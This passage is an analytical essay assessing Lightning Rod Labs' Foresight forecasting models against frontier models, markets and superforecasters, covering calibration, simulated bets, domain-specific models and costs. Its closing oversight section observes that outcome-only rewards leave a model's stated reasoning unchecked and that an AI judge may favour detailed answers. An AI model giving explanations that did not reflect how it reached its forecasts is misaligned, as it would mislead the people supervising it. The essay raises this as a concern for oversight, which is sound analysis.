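| o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

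The lead over o1 is statistically significant, but only narrowly. In the first preprint, from May 2025, Turtel and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.193, no significant difference from o1 (p = 0.23), and an ECE of 0.042. The final accuracy claim is therefore a little stronger than the original, and the calibration claim is weaker. A second version of the model, trained with a different algorithm, scored 0.192 in the published paper, and its lead over o1 wasn't significant. The wording in the final abstract, "match or surpass", is about right.

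Combining seven forecasts probably helped too. An earlier version, which was trained on a tenth as many questions and gave one forecast per question, scored 0.199. The published comparison doesn't include a seven-forecast version of o1. All the models scored much worse than the market price.

Other teams have had similar results. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, an independent project, used daily news to write training questions, much as Turtel's company does, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters to forecast as well as GPT-OSS-120B, which is 15 times larger. The trained model also made fewer factual errors on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells model training as a service, has published a recipe, *Forecasting with RL*, that refers readers to Turtel's 2025 paper for the set-up. The recipe needs only 1,024 training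 questions, and most of the improvement comes in the first pass through them.

The larger models in these comparisons did not receive the same training as the small ones. Turtel's team later trained one of the larger models, GPT-OSS-120B, and lowered its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165 on their test. An 8-billion-parameter model that matches the version of GPT-OSS-120B without that training has made up for its size by specializing. It quite possibly could not match a large model that was equally specialized.

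The small models also had help finding news. For the February 2025 paper, GPT-4o wrote the search queries, so the 14-billion-parameter models matched GPT-4o partly by using evidence it had helped to find. In both 2025 papers, the models learned to weigh articles collected for them but not to search for articles themselves. Forecasting a new question requires both skills. The *AlphaBet* team trained both and found gains in each, but its model, GLM-4.5-Air, is not especially small.

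### The company's Polymarket tests

Lightning Rod Labs used live questions for its August 2025 test of Foresight-32B, which removes most worries about leakage. Turtel explained in the company's *Foresight-32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions* that the models forecast on July 25 without seeing market prices, and the company collected the answers a month later. It kept questions with at least $1,000 of trading and a price between 5% and 95%, because most Polymarket prices are close to 0 or 1 and such questions test very little. Foresight-32B scored 0.199, its base model 0.253 (slightly worse than always answering 50%) and the market 0.170. Foresight led the other language models in five of eight categories, but OpenAI's o3 was better on politics and business. Foresight beat the market only in sports.

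A later company page, *Prediction Market Betting*, gives GPT-5 a Brier score of 0.207 on the same 251 questions, but according to the original post, GPT-5 came out after the test had begun and didn't take part. Either the company ran GPT-5 afterwards, in which case its forecasts weren't live, or the score belongs to another model. In either case, a lead of 0.008 on so few questions would be weak evidence of a difference in skill, because the standard error would be around 0.011 if the models' errors varied about as much as in the comparison with o1.

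In July 2026 Lightning Rod Labs tested Foresight V4 on Polymarket questions that had resolved in the first three months of the year. Every model got the same context. The last column is a rough estimate of what each model would score with its calibration corrected, calculated by subtracting the square of the ECE, as in the previous section.

| | Brier score | ECE | Brier score if recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
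| Foresight V4, full reasoning | 0.1633 | 0.0645 | 0.159 |
| Foresight V3 | 0.1711 | 0.0565 | 0.168 |
| Foresight V4, low effort | 0.1737 | 0.0764 | 0.168 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1783 | 0.0979 | 0.169 |
| GPT-5 | 0.1844 | 0.1046 | 0.173 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1903 | 0.1418 | 0.170 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.1927 | 0.1348 | 0.175 |

These rough estimates suggest that most of the lead V3 and low-effort V4 have over GPT-5.4 and Gemini comes from better calibration, which a client could easily correct for with a few hundred answered questions. After that correction, only V4 with full reasoning keeps a clear lead, of about 0.010.

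V3 has the lowest calibration error in the table, so V4 probably beat it by better distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. Low-effort V4 is worse than V3 on both measures.

The company gave neither the number of questions nor any margins of error. Judging again by the comparison with o1, V4's lead of 0.015 over GPT-5.4 would need roughly 400 to 700 questions to be statistically significant, and low-effort V4's lead of less than 0.005 would need several thousand. The company also chose and filtered the questions itself. It left out newer Claude models because their training data might have contained the answers. That's the right precaution for a test on past events, but it means that the models V4 was compared with were no longer new when it came out.

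### Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena, a benchmark run by University of Chicago researchers, tests models on live events from the prediction market Kalshi. A search model collects news about each event, and every competing model receives the same news and market prices (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-as-a-Prophet*). In April 2026 Lightning Rod Labs announced that Foresight V3 had reached first place overall, ahead of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This is the best evidence that one of Turtel's small models can beat frontier models, because outsiders chose the questions and ran the test, and nobody knew the answers in advance.

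It is harder to tell how much better V3 was, because the text of the announcement ranks the models without giving their scores. The top scores on this leaderboard can be close. In Yang and colleagues' results from October 2025, before V3 existed, GPT-5 scored 0.184, Grok-4 0.189 and Claude Sonnet 4 0.194, each with a margin of error of 0.005 or 0.006. The market price scored 0.187. If V3's lead was as small as GPT-5's, it would be weak evidence of a real difference. The ranking also dates from April, so it doesn't show how V3 compares with models released since.

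Sports made up 76% of the 1,367 events in that dataset. V3 ranked first both in sports and overall, and an earlier Foresight model had led in sports across 2,041 events. V3's overall rank may therefore depend largely on sports. Yang and colleagues found that their results held up when they gave the other categories more weight, but V3 was added later, so that check didn't include it.

In an experiment on 100 events, models forecast best with both news and market prices, and worst with neither. A model on Prophet Arena can start from the market price, which is already a good forecast, and decide whether to adjust it. That is useful, but models in the August 2025 test had to forecast without prices. Yang and colleagues also found that several frontier models beat the market on forecasts made well in advance, while the market did better as the resolution approached. They excluded forecasts made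 in the last three hours, when quick access to news matters more than reasoning.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, casts doubt on earlier claims that AI had caught up with good human forecasters, which were often based on past questions. In one test on 177 Metaculus questions, a language model scored 0.0934 against the human crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better), but only after the researchers applied Platt scaling to the model's forecasts and not to the crowd's. Without scaling, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

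ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. It scores them on a "Brier Index", where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. According to Lightning Rod Labs, the superforecaster median ranked first on July 6, 2026, with 69.3, and Foresight V3 ranked fourth with 67.7. The company wrote that the best AI forecasters, among which it counted V3, were now "statistically indistinguishable from the best humans".

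The institute made a similar announcement ten days later, titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It named systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, but not Foresight. Its test gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. A p-value of 0.14 means that, if the two sides were equally good, a gap at least this large in the superforecasters' favor would occur about one time in seven. That doesn't prove that the superforecasters are better or that the two sides are equal. The institute sensibly cautions, among other caveats, that its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

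Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected within days. In *Not So Fast*, it pointed out that the human scores come from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Its own superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers, and research has found that teams do better. Good Judgment's Warren Hatch added, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, that the newer models and the superforecasters haven't answered any of the same questions.

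The institute tries to make up for the different questions with a statistical adjustment. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the code for questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which count for half the overall score. The adjustment subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's, and the average of these differences is d. The published score is then

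100 × (1 − √(C + d)),

where C is the market's average squared error over all such questions. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, so their d is −0.0173. In August C was 0.0769, which gave them a score of 75.6. In April the same forecasts had scored 80.3, because C was lower. V3's 67.7 can therefore be compared with other scores from the same day, but not with scores from other months.

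Subtracting the market's error would still be unfair if the market were easier to beat on some questions than on others. Dominus found that forecasters in general do better against the market when its price is near 50%. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions moved their d only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. Hatch is right that the questions were different, but the difference seems to matter less than one would expect for this half of the benchmark. The age of the human forecasts is a more serious problem, and no adjustment can show how a superforecasting team would do today.

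Good Judgment also suspects that models copy market prices. On these questions ForecastBench can show forecasters the price from ten days before the forecast is due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus calculated that submitting that price unchanged would score about 70.9, which is higher than the institute's own test models typically scored with the price (68.1) or without it (51.5). Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

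The models saw market prices, which weakens the claim that they show independent judgment. This didn't give them an unfair advantage over the people, who also saw the prices. One superforecaster wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

V3's 67.7 isn't directly comparable with the 70.9 for copying, because the 67.7 also covers questions generated from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The institute thinks models have an advantage on those questions because they can look up a lot of data and work out base rates. In its July announcement, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table of such questions. The company's post gives only V3's overall score, so readers can't tell how much each half of the questions contributed to its rank.

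Good Judgment, Hatch and Dominus criticize the benchmark or what people conclude from it. None of them mentions Foresight, but their objections also apply to V3's result. Lightning Rod Labs conceded in its post that there are "fair questions" about the comparison, citing the 2024 panel and the different questions, but called ForecastBench the best source so far. The institute had already acknowledged the age of the human forecasts in its July announcement, where it also promised a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Lightning Rod Labs has also entered V4.

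### People and bots on the same questions

Hatch wants people and AI to answer the same questions at the same time, with the same information and scoring. Metaculus runs a very similar contest between its professional forecasters and AI bots. Good Judgment noted in July that the professionals had won "by a large margin" in every quarter, but that was already becoming outdated. In head-to-head scoring, where 0 is a tie, the team of the ten best bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, a gap far too small to be significant.

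Individual bots did less well than the team. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot that season, so combining bots accounts for part of the team's success. Hatch would add that Metaculus professionals aren't superforecasters, although those four are presumably skilled enough for most forecasting purposes.

The blogger Scott Alexander goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. He mostly credits specialized systems, which surround a model with forecasting software, and thinks general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. This supports Turtel's view that specializing helps, but it doesn't show that a small model is enough, because these systems can use large models. If Alexander is right about the six-month gap, a small model's lead in accuracy won't last long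 unless its maker keeps retraining it, and clients will need other reasons to choose one. Lightning Rod Labs already offers some. For example, V3 runs on a single GPU, and clients can keep it in their own cloud.

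## Markets, decisions and oversight

A forecaster can be less accurate than a market overall and still make money from it by having information that some of its prices don't reflect. In 2025 Turtel and colleagues tested whether their 14-billion-parameter models could do this by simulating bets on 1,265 Polymarket questions. The market had been more accurate overall than every model on those questions.

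### The simulated bets

Each model bought one share per question. A share pays $1 if its side wins and nothing if it loses. Suppose the last quoted price for "yes" is 50 cents and the model forecasts 60%. The model buys "yes" at 51 cents, where the extra cent allows for fees and a slightly worse price. It gains 49 cents if the event happens and loses 51 if it doesn't. On average, the bet earns 9 cents if the true chance is 60%, but loses one cent if the market's 50% is right. A model that forecast 40% would buy "no" for 51 cents.

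One trained model made $52 on $433 of bets, a 12% return, and the other made $54 on $428, a 13% return. OpenAI's o1 made $39, and the untrained model also made a profit.

The $52 profit is unlikely to be luck. If the market prices had been right, a model's expected loss would have been about $13 because of the one-cent allowance, give or take $14. The true range is wider, because this estimate treats the bets as independent and Polymarket often lists several questions about one event. The trained model's $13 lead over o1 could much more easily be luck. If the two models took opposite sides on only a tenth of the questions, luck would typically move the gap between them by about $9.

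Even the untrained model made money, which is odd. Polymarket's prices may have been poor on uncertain questions. Nearly all of the best model's profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Another possible explanation is leaked news, which, as Turtel pointed out in August 2025, would help every model but not the market. His team had used OpenAI's o3 to find and remove questions with leaks. In the live test that August, where leaks were impossible, Lightning Rod Labs found that only Foresight-32B and o3 made a simulated profit. This result is consistent with some leakage in the earlier test, although the models, questions and betting rule had all changed.

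The August rule placed a bet only when the model's forecast differed from the price by more than the model's expected calibration error (ECE). Turtel expected these bets to profit because the advantage would exceed the model's typical error. That doesn't follow, because a forecaster who gives every question the base rate can have an ECE of zero. Under this rule, that forecaster would bet against nearly every price and lose to any market whose prices distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

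The profits also depend on low trading costs. The $52 comes to about four cents a share after the one-cent allowance, so actual costs of five cents a share would wipe it out. In a market with a ten-cent gap between the buying and selling prices, a trader who buys immediately pays five cents above the midpoint before any fees. A professional high-frequency trader, commenting on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, listed such gaps, fees and disputes over how questions resolve as reasons trading faster doesn't necessarily make more money.

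Trading volume is a bigger problem. The 2025 simulation accepted any market with some trading and bought one share in each, and a much larger order would have moved the price. A 12% return on $433 is therefore weak evidence of what $100,000 would have returned.

Lightning Rod Labs has published no record of real trading. Its results page describes the 2025 profits as coming from "live trading simulations", but that test used past questions. The closest thing to a real trading record comes from Numinous, a forecasting competition with cash rewards. Numinous's founder, Marc Graczyk, says in Lightning Rod Labs' *Forecasting Geopolitical Risk with Foresight Learning* that his team trades on Polymarket's military-strike markets, but he gives no returns.

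The same post calls competitors' spending on the company's models the "strongest signal" that specialist models outperform larger ones. The spending is good evidence that people find the models useful. But one of the three competitors' programs in the post averages Foresight V3 with several much larger models, which suggests that its author wanted both kinds of model.

### Six specialized models

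Turtel's case for professional use depends more on models trained for one subject. His profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and research, lists papers on company filings and supply chains and shows that he submitted another on hospital notes. Posts and product pages from Lightning Rod Labs describe models for the regional economy, military strikes and the Trump administration's actions. The company ran all six tests itself, though it has released several of the test sets for others to check.

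In *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to read a summary of a US company's disclosed risks and forecast whether its later filings would report a particular event. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim gave GPT-OSS-120B a patient's notes up to a random moment and asked, for example, whether the patient would receive dialysis before discharge. In both projects, Google's Gemini wrote the questions and determined the answers from later documents.

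Lightning Rod Labs' *Turning Fed Beige Book PDFs Into A Calibrated AI Economic Forecaster* describes a model that reads one edition of the Federal Reserve's survey of regional business conditions and forecasts the contents of the next. The company's *Economic Forecasting* reports the model's scores. Another model forecasts military strikes, such as whether a Ukrainian drone will hit a certain refinery by a certain date. A third forecasts the Trump administration's actions. The company's *Trump-Forecaster* says that 2,108 questions were generated for it from five news searches, and *Trump Admin Actions* compares its calibration with GPT-5's.

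The comparison model below is GPT-5.4 for strikes and GPT-5 for everything else. The base-rate scores for the regional economy and strikes are calculated from the published skill scores.

| Subject | Test questions | Brier, trained | Brier, GPT | Brier, base rate | ECE, trained | ECE, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings | 500 | 0.198 | 0.199 | 0.224 | 0.029 | 0.081 |
| Supply chains | 452 | 0.079 | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.053 | 0.130 |
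| Regional economy | — | 0.155 | 0.199 | 0.165 | 0.029 | 0.188 |
| Hospital notes | 500 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.042 |
| Military strikes | 993 | 0.221 | 0.247 | 0.250 | 0.099 | 0.206 |
| Trump's actions | 682 | 0.194 | — | — | 0.079 | 0.091 |

On filings and strikes, the trained models' advantage over GPT is mostly in calibration. After the same rough recalibration as in the Polymarket tests, GPT-5 would score better on filings (0.192 against 0.197), and GPT-5.4 would score better on strikes (0.204 against 0.211). The untrained base model for strikes would score about 0.213, so training seems to have taught it how confident to be, but not much about which strikes would happen. The company's post says that its model beats GPT-5.4 by "8.4×" on the Brier skill score, but that figure is 11.8% divided by 1.4%, and it is so large mainly because GPT-5.4's score is close to zero.

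The supply-chain result is the strongest. Turtel and colleagues report how often a disruption followed each model's highest 10% of forecasts, and the percentages correspond to 46 alerts per model. Their trained model was right on 16, compared with 6 for the untrained model, and recalibration can't produce that gain. GPT-5 was right on 4, and random picks would have been right on about 5.

The test doesn't show whether the model learned this from the news. Each question also gave the index's current value and latest change, and an index that has just fallen sharply may tend to bounce back. Turtel and colleagues compared the model with a constant forecast and with other language models, but not with a simple statistical model of the index. That comparison would be easy to run and would show how much reading the news adds.

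On hospital notes, the trained model and GPT-5 are practically tied. Training raised the base model's AUC from 0.699 to 0.799. The published figures imply that, of the 50 events each model rated most likely, 42 happened for the trained model, 41 for GPT-5 and 32 for the base model. But the 500 questions come from only about 50 hospital admissions, so the effective sample is smaller. The questions also mix common events with rare ones, so a model can raise its AUC by learning that transfusions are more common than deaths, without getting better at identifying which patients are in danger. Turtel and colleagues caution that the data come from a single hospital, that either model may have been exposed to the data before, and that their model isn't a product ready for use.

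The other two results are harder to judge. On the regional economy, recalibration would cut the lead over GPT-5 from 0.044 to 0.010 or less, and the company's post doesn't give the number of test questions. The Trump model's ECE is only 0.012 lower than GPT-5's when both are given the news, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 682 questions.

### The cost of keeping forecasts current

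Lightning Rod Labs puts the cost of Foresight V4's low-effort mode at $3.30 per 1,000 forecasts. Updating 500 questions daily would therefore cost $1.65 a day, or about $600 a year. Asking each question five times to reduce noise would raise that to about $3,000. Full reasoning costs roughly as much as GPT-5, about six times the low-effort price, so updating each question once a day would cost around $3,600 a year.

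Human forecasts cost far more than automated ones. According to a September 2025 news report, a top forecaster's answer to one question costs tens of thousands of dollars. Even at $10,000 each, 500 questions would cost $5 million before anyone updated the forecasts. Anthony Vassalo, who co-directs the Forecasting Initiative at the think tank RAND, said in the same report that a first round on all the questions he tracks would take people months. He needs an AI to be "as good as the crowd," not as good as a superforecaster, and a reliable one could show him which questions deserve his best people.

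This is the most convincing use for Turtel's models, although the crowd is a high standard to meet. On Metaculus, the crowd's combined forecast would have ranked fourth among individual forecasters. A client would also pay more than $600, because the benchmark behind the company's price supplied the news with each question and the client would have to pay for searching. Reading 500 forecasts at a minute each would take more than eight hours, and that time would cost far more than the computing.

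The model with the best Brier score may not be the best one for choosing which questions to pass on to experts. Turtel and colleagues suggest that extra information is especially valuable for ranking cases, while low noise matters more when someone acts on a single forecast. A noisy model that updates daily would also lead Vassalo's experts to investigate meaningless changes.

### From a forecast to a decision

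Lightning Rod Labs' *How We Built the #1 AI Forecaster* presents three of these specialized models under the heading "Every business decision is a prediction". CoreWeave makes a stronger claim in its description of Turtel's podcast interview, saying that such models are "directly improving business outcomes". None of the six tests measured a decision or its results.

Suppose a firm can buy backup stock for $20,000, and a supply disruption would cost it $100,000. If the stock would prevent the whole loss, it is worth buying whenever the chance of disruption is above 20%. If it would prevent only half the loss, the threshold is 40%. So even with a perfectly calibrated forecast of a 30% chance of disruption, the firm also needs to forecast how much of the loss the stock would prevent.

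The two kinds of forecast are easily confused, as the hospital model shows. Turtel and colleagues conclude that such training can produce models that "anticipate what patients may need next". But a forecast of whether a patient will start a certain drug predicts what the doctors will do, which matches what the patient needs only if the doctors are right. The problem is worse for forecasts of death. If doctors always treat a dangerous infection at once and most patients recover, the model will learn that the infection carries a low risk, and a doctor who delayed treatment because of that forecast could kill someone.

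Forecasts can also change the events they predict. Suppose an outbreak has a 60% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough precautions to lower the chance by half a point. A published forecast of 60% would lower the chance to 30% and so be wrong, but a forecast of 40% would be right. An accurate forecast must exist if people's reaction to the number has no sudden jumps. A commenter on Alexander's blog argued for the same conclusion under a stricter condition, that people never react out of proportion to the number. If the reaction does jump, there may be no accurate forecast. For example, if a ministry acts only on forecasts of 50% or more, and acting cuts the chance from 60% to 10%, every forecast it could receive is wrong.

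Proper scoring rules don't solve this, because they reward honesty only when the forecast can't affect the outcome. Suppose a bank run has a 30% chance if the published forecast is 30%, and a 95% chance if it is 95%. Both forecasts are accurate, but their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and about 0.05. Lower is better, so the forecast that makes the run more likely gets the better score. Turtel's training avoids this problem because it uses past events, which new forecasts can't change. The problem would arise if his company chose between models by their live scores on events that clients were acting on. Ordinary retraining on those events would also cause a milder problem, because a warning that prevented an event would be recorded as a false alarm.

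### How much is predictable

Automated forecasts are less valuable if many events are close to unpredictable. Daniel Reeves makes this argument from a 2010 study he co-wrote, in which the typical error of prediction markets was only 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models for American football and 6% smaller for box office revenue. If markets full of motivated people improve so little on simple models, the remaining error may be mostly due to chance.

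Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues deliberately match teams evenly, so a large gain in skill looks small there. In the football data, knowing the two teams' records reduced the error by 0.8 points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4. He calculates that professional forecasters on Metaculus beat always guessing 50% by 0.13 on the Brier score, while the football markets beat it by 0.04. He gives about 70% odds that AI will forecast far better than the best people.

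He is right that football doesn't set the limit for geopolitics. But the comparison with 50% overstates the professionals' skill, since some geopolitical questions are so easy that a simple base rate would also do well on them. And when Reeves and his co-authors looked only at mismatched football games, the market's lead over the simple model was still small. Alexander's own estimates of the remaining gains are modest. If a market prices an event at 50% and the event happens, he thinks the best possible AI would have given it a 54% to 62% chance on average, though he calls his arithmetic "napkin math".

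The results from Turtel's specialized models show how much uncertainty is left, but they don't settle the dispute. The models' Brier scores are 6% (regional economy) to 27% (hospital notes) better than those from forecasting the base rate. Better models may reduce the remaining uncertainty, but according to the supply-chain paper, the loose connection between news and disruptions limits how accurate any such forecast can be.

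### Oversight

Turtel's papers and his company's posts don't discuss AI safety or how people should supervise AI systems. His method has a consequence for supervision, though this is an inference, not his claim. The reward scores the model's probability against the outcome, but it doesn't check whether the model's stated reasoning is true or produced the forecast. His 2025 training did penalize gibberish and missing explanations, and it could add a bonus for an explanation's quality, but that quality was judged by another program rather than by the outcome.

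In the hospital study, Gemini acted as judge and rated the trained model's reasoning above the base model's in 84% of 50 comparisons. This is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the trained model's answers were also more detailed, and a language model may rate detailed answers higher even when the reasoning is no better.

A supervisor would therefore have to rely mainly on the model's record, which works well for frequent events and badly for rare ones. If a model gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent disasters whose true chance is 3%, there is about a one-in-five chance that at most one happens and the model's record looks accurate.
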